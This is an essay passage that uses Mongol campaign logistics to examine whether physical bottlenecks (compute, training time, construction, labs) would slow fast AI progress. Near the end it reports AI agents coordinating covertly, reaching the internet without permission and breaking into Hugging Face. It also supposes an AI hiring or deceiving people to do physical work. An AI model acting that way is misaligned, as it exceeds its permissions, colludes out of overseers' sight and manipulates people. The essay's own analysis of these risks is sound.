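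The Mongols could overcome a delay if their rulers were willing to keep paying for the war. More time did not help where conditions limited the size of a garrison. There they needed local allies, a different kind of army or neighbours too weak to attack. Speed was essential when a campaign had to end before the thaw or the rains. Two extra weeks hardly mattered in a war of 28 years, but they could ruin a campaign like this. Defenders who could only slow the Mongols down therefore sometimes did them serious harm.

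### What would prove that a limit was decisive?

A limit was decisive if the campaign would probably have ended differently without it. The most direct evidence would be a record of commanders discussing the limit before deciding what to do. The advice of Toghan's generals in 1288 comes close, although historians know it from a later compilation. Hülegü's letter about Syria is less direct because he wrote it afterwards.

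The explanation also has to fit the timing of the withdrawal. Commanders can leave before a shortage begins, so a historian needs some sign that they expected one, even if no horses were starving yet. For Novgorod, this could be an order that gave the approaching thaw as the reason to turn back. A description of mud in late March would show that the Mongols had reason to worry about the thaw, but not that they turned back because of it.

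Ghazan's departure from Syria in 1300 is the best example for separating the effect of climate from that of enemy resistance, because he had beaten the Mamluk army and still left before summer. His supplies suggest he had always planned to. This is strong evidence that the climate determined when the main army left, but it does not prove that the climate determined who would rule Syria. Ghazan might have kept the country with a small garrison if he had destroyed the Mamluk army instead of letting much of it escape.

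## How physical limits might slow a fast AI system

Mongol riders could outpace almost any opponent, but they still had to wait for grass, ice and siege engines. A fast AI system could face a similar problem. It might plan and act far faster than people but still be slowed by physical processes, since factories take years to build and cells take days to grow. The Mongol example illustrates this problem but cannot be used to estimate how much it would slow AI. The evidence about AI comes from economic models and from early measurements of AI at work in software and laboratories.

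### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer scientist Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job helps only in proportion to the time that part takes. The usual formula is

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where S is the speed-up of the whole job, p is the share of the original time that goes on the improved part, and s is how many times faster that part becomes.

Suppose marching takes a quarter of a year-long campaign, and sieges, rest and negotiation take the remainder. If the army marches twice as fast, the campaign goes only 1.14 times as fast. Even if the army could arrive instantly, the campaign would last nine months. The table shows the speed-up of the whole job for other values.

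| Share of the time that gets faster | 2 times faster | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.14 | 1.29 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 9.17 | 10 |
| 99% | 1.98 | 9.17 | 50.3 | 100 |

When an AI system does most steps very fast, the step that is still slow becomes the bottleneck, and it sets the pace of the whole operation however fast the other steps become.

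The formula assumes that the job stays the same, but an army that marched twice as fast might go further instead of finishing early. If it still spent three months marching and nine on everything else, it would cover twice the distance. Another computer scientist, John Gustafson, proposed counting the total work done in the same time, which here is 1.25 times the original amount. A faster AI system could also take on more work instead of finishing early. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites the economist William Stanley Jevons, who noticed that Britain burned more coal after steam engines became more efficient, because cheaper power made new uses worthwhile.

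The share of work that AI can speed up is also growing. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites a count by the AI company Anthropic of its own research and development. By that count, AI systems completed 26 per cent of the work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1 per cent earlier in the year. If that work had taken 26 per cent of the total time and AI now did it instantly, research and development would go 1.35 times faster. At 90 per cent, it would go ten times faster. So a bottleneck that looks severe today may not be severe next year, unless better AI cannot remove it.

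### Why intelligence might not be enough

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues that extra intelligence helps less and less once other things become scarce, and he names five such limits. Experiments take real time, some questions need data that nobody has collected, and some systems are too complex to predict well. People may also resist a project or have to stay involved in it, and nothing can get around the laws of physics. Amodei thinks AI will probably help build better AI, but he writes in a footnote that "its effect will eventually be limited by non-intelligence factors".

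A reader who quotes this footnote in the online discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* doesn't see how anyone could be confident that most of these bottlenecks can't be sped up or avoided. The objection is fair, because a better planner may need fewer experiments and a good simulation can replace some of them. But finding a way around a limit also takes time. Kublai eventually got past the Song's river defences with ships and foreign engineers, years after the war began.

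The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give broader reasons to expect slow change. In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, based on their joint work, Narayanan separates the invention of a method from the products built on it, their first users, and the later changes in how people work. He warns that tests of a model do not show whether a product is useful. One of his examples is factory electrification. Owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they redesigned the building and the work around it, which took decades.

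In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many limits on the power of AI systems, even those that improve themselves, lie outside the systems, and they recommend placing limits there. A company can limit an AI system by refusing to connect it to its machines, but a competitor can choose differently. Physical limits don't depend on such choices, since neither company can make cells divide at will.

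A reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI an ordinary technology. History supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that thousands of firms take a long time to reorganise. It is less relevant to a single company that uses AI on its own research, or to a small group that wants to cause harm, because neither has to wait for the rest of the economy to adopt anything.

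### Faster code and slower laboratories

Software is a good place to look for bottlenecks because AI already does so much of the coding. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent, but releases of finished software rose by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match. MIT Sloan describes their work in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

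If these figures measured speed, Amdahl's law would imply that coding had taken about 36 per cent of the time needed to produce a release. That is only a rough estimate, because 180 per cent is the top of the range and more activity is not the same as faster work. But the law predicts such a gap when testing, review and decisions about what to build do not speed up with the coding.

AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, show a similar gap when they do research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes tests in which agents took on the central questions of two unpublished papers. They had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. Two papers are a small sample, and poor judgement held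 the agents back, which a better model might correct without any change in the physical world.

Hands-on work is harder to test. Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised laboratory trial with 153 novices and found that help from AI did not significantly improve results on the main measure. This suggests that good advice was not enough to make up for inexperience in the lab. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it cannot show how much newer ones would help.

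More recently, AI agents have run a physics laboratory. In *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026), one model acted as principal investigator, another ran computations on a supercomputer, and a third operated the instruments. Human researchers had assembled the apparatus, told the agents what it could do, and set limits on voltage and power. People did the physical work once, at the start, and the agents could then use the equipment without waiting for them.

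That arrangement reduces the delay only where one set of instruments can serve many experiments. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that agents designed experiments in catalysis, but nobody has run them, so their quality is unknown. According to the paper, the need for people on site protects experimental work from automation for now, but not the thinking around it. If that thinking took almost no effort, laboratories could have far more proposals than they could test, and the main benefit would come from choosing the best ones.

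### Can AI researchers make up for scarce computing power?

An AI system can become more capable without building anything. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* explains how this could work with a fixed number of chips. Better algorithms make the digital researchers running on those chips more effective, and those researchers then find still better algorithms. The process can sustain itself if doubling the research effort at least doubles the quality of the algorithms.

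AI research also needs computing power, or compute, for experiments. If every new idea needs a large experiment, a million digital researchers could be waiting for the same chips. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, more researchers can largely make up for a shortage of compute, but if it is below 1, the shortage eventually stops further gains.

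Suppose researchers and compute start with equal weight, and the number of researchers then rises a hundredfold while compute stays the same. With an elasticity of 2.58, research effort rises about 35-fold. With an elasticity of 0.5 it almost doubles, and with zero it does not rise.

The value of 2.58 comes from *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), which used 27 yearly observations of four AI companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024. As compute became cheaper relative to salaries, the companies used much more of it per employee, which suggests that compute and employees can replace each other.

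Whitfill and Wu then tried a second model, in which useful experiments have to grow along with the largest AI systems, and estimated an elasticity of −0.10. Their theory doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On this estimate, adding researchers without more compute would bring almost no progress.

The second estimate seems less reliable. Whitfill and Wu lacked better data, so they assumed that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. In the second model, the number of full-sized experiments a company could run therefore never changed, though it is one of the two inputs they wanted to study. They warn that this estimate could be badly wrong. The first estimate uses better data, but it ignores the possibility that larger models need larger experiments.

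How much limited compute would slow a fast AI system depends largely on whether small experiments can predict what will work in a large model. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, and might learn to do it better. But a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one. They reasonably call the evidence on compute mixed.

Some work also has to happen in order. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double its output in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test each improvement before starting on the next. Likewise, many calculations in a training run need the results of earlier ones. More chips allow more runs at once, but only better technology,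 such as faster chips, can shorten each sequence.

Trammell adds that a large group of researchers has to avoid duplicating work and combine its results. AI agents could be much better at this than people, since they can share code and records instantly, but there would still be a limit to how many could usefully work together. He describes three possibilities. If methods of coordination improve as fast as the number of digital researchers grows, an explosion in AI progress can happen as in the usual models. If they improve more slowly, the explosion happens later, or growth merely settles at a higher rate. Nobody has measured which is most likely. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large teams of agents the same problem and seeing when extra agents stop helping.

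Training time may keep AI progress from accelerating as much as the most dramatic forecasts suggest. Chan and colleagues calculate that after AI had taken over all AI research, progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half, if no other bottleneck appeared. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. But they report that a training run can take three months or more. If each year's worth of progress required one three-month run that nobody could shorten, progress could be at most four times faster than today. Developers might avoid this limit by repeatedly improving an existing model or by finding ways to train with less computation, but it is unclear how far either method can go.

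### Is AI progress already feeding itself?

Nine economists and AI researchers have tried to estimate how close AI research is to speeding itself up. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would accelerate even with no growth in human labour, chips or other outside inputs. In their model, this happens when the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

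1. **The return to research.** The efficiency of algorithms and the research effort behind them have both roughly tripled each year, so they put this at about 1.
2. **The effect of better algorithms on capability.** They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score. A tripling of efficiency adds about 7 points, which gives a value of 6.5 in the model.
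3. **The effect of capability on research.** This is how much more research gets done for each extra point on the index, and almost nobody has measured it.

Given the first two numbers, the threshold for the third is a gain in research productivity of about 15 per cent per additional point, since 0.15 × 6.5 is roughly 1.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual productivity gain at 9 per cent a point. Anthropic's best models rose 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, and its staff reported that AI had made them four times as productive. The estimate is that fourfold gain compounded over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's figure is very likely too high. If the true gain was twofold, the top of the range in a separate survey of technical workers, the result is about 4 per cent a point.

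However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, it would have averaged about 19 per cent a point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe that the gain per point is rising, and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Their calculation is good evidence against such an acceleration over the whole period, but much weaker evidence about the coming year.

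Even a real acceleration might not last. If AI improves only one of two processes that a system needs, the other becomes the bottleneck, as in Amdahl's law. Some improvements also have a maximum. Code that already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, which could stall until AI learns to improve the slower parts too.

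Narrow AI abilities, such as optimising code, are quicker to test than the broad ones that affect the economy. A program can check in seconds whether new code runs faster, while a new drug or a better way to run a hospital takes far longer to test. AI could therefore improve quickly at software and mathematics for some time before factories or hospitals changed much.

Chan and colleagues are more confident than Cunningham and colleagues that an explosion could happen, but they are mainly discussing a later stage, when AI does all the research. They cite estimates from 1.2 to 1.9 for the return to research, where anything above 1 means progress accelerates after full automation. The two papers are compatible, since gains could be too small for an explosion today and still be large enough once AI can do every task.

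### Data centres and robot factories

An AI company that runs short of compute can buy more, but it depends on construction and chip supply. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) estimates that a very large data centre takes one to three years to build. Colossus, an AI supercomputer that needs about 300 megawatts of power, took only 122 days to build. Meta's planned Hyperion site, at more than 1,500 megawatts, was expected to take four or five years.

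The Colossus data center shows that a determined company can build in four months what normally takes one or two years. That is a large gain, but still much slower than software, where a developer can put an improved program to work almost immediately. Larger sites also take longer to build, although companies can open them one building at a time.

Spending has eased some of these limits. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026), Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, and money does not always overcome local opposition. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that residents' protests led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

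In the longer run, AI might do the building itself. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that AI able to do all mental work could soon do physical work too, because the robots it would need are fairly easy to build. The article uses US government records of what each industry buys from the others to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year, instead of once every few decades.

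*How fast is post-AGI growth*, a podcast page from the Oxford research institute Forethought, gives the same yearly doubling. It says the result holds under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation, and that a shortage of raw materials is not a hard barrier. The two pages seem to rely on the same calculation, so they are not independent support for it.

The estimate applies to an economy that no longer needs human workers. It does not include the time needed to build the first robots, test them and connect them to existing factories, which is the period that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to be slow. Once yearly doubling began, output would grow about a thousandfold in ten years, but it would only double in the first year. A government could increase weapons production faster than that by converting factories it already had.

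### Where the comparison with the Mongols fails

Computing power is the closest thing an AI system has to pasture. Each running copy needs chips and electricity, so a given set of data centres can support only so many copies, much as a plain can feed only so many horses. But the computation each copy needs can fall quickly, while the Mongols could not breed horses that needed far less grass each year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability drops to a third each year. If the computation needed to run a model fell equally fast, the same chips could support 27 times as many copies after three years.

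AI systems also have no equivalent of winter pasture or the spring thaw. Batu had to consider the season when he turned back from Novgorod, and Hülegü's horses could not stay together in Syria through the summer, so a delay could ruin a whole Mongol campaign. An AI project that misses a deadline loses time and money, and perhaps its lead over a rival, but its software will still work the following year. The limits that only delayed a Mongol conquest or capped the size of an army are therefore the more useful comparison.

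Many harmful acts need no physical work. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which about 1,200 AI agents at OpenAI were supposed to complete security tests separately. Instead, they coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents did not have to build or move anything, so almost the whole operation could run at the speed of software.

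Physical limits can even favour the attacker. Most of the Mongols' opponents had food and fodder nearby, while the invaders had to find theirs. Chan and colleagues give an opposite case, in which AI could speed up the design of both a virus and a vaccine. The virus spreads by itself, but people have to manufacture the vaccine, transport it and give it to one patient after another, so slow factories and deliveries would mainly hold back the defence.

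The comparison works better for limits that an attacker can overcome by using other people's labor. The Yuan used the ships and crews of the people they had conquered instead of turning their own horsemen into sailors. An AI system without hands could likewise rely on people to do physical work, as the agents in the quantum laboratory did. Its operators could pay for that work, and a system acting on its own might be able to hire people or deceive them into doing it. Those tasks would go at human speed, but the system could have many groups working at once.

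Time gained in this way is useful only if someone prepares. Hungary's rulers had more than forty years between the two great Mongol invasions and used them to build castles and strengthen their cavalry. Chan and colleagues think AI progress could outrun normal policymaking, so governments would need plans ready beforehand. They want AI companies to report how much of their research AI is doing and how fast their systems are improving. Without such reports, a government might not know the delay had begun until much of it had passed.
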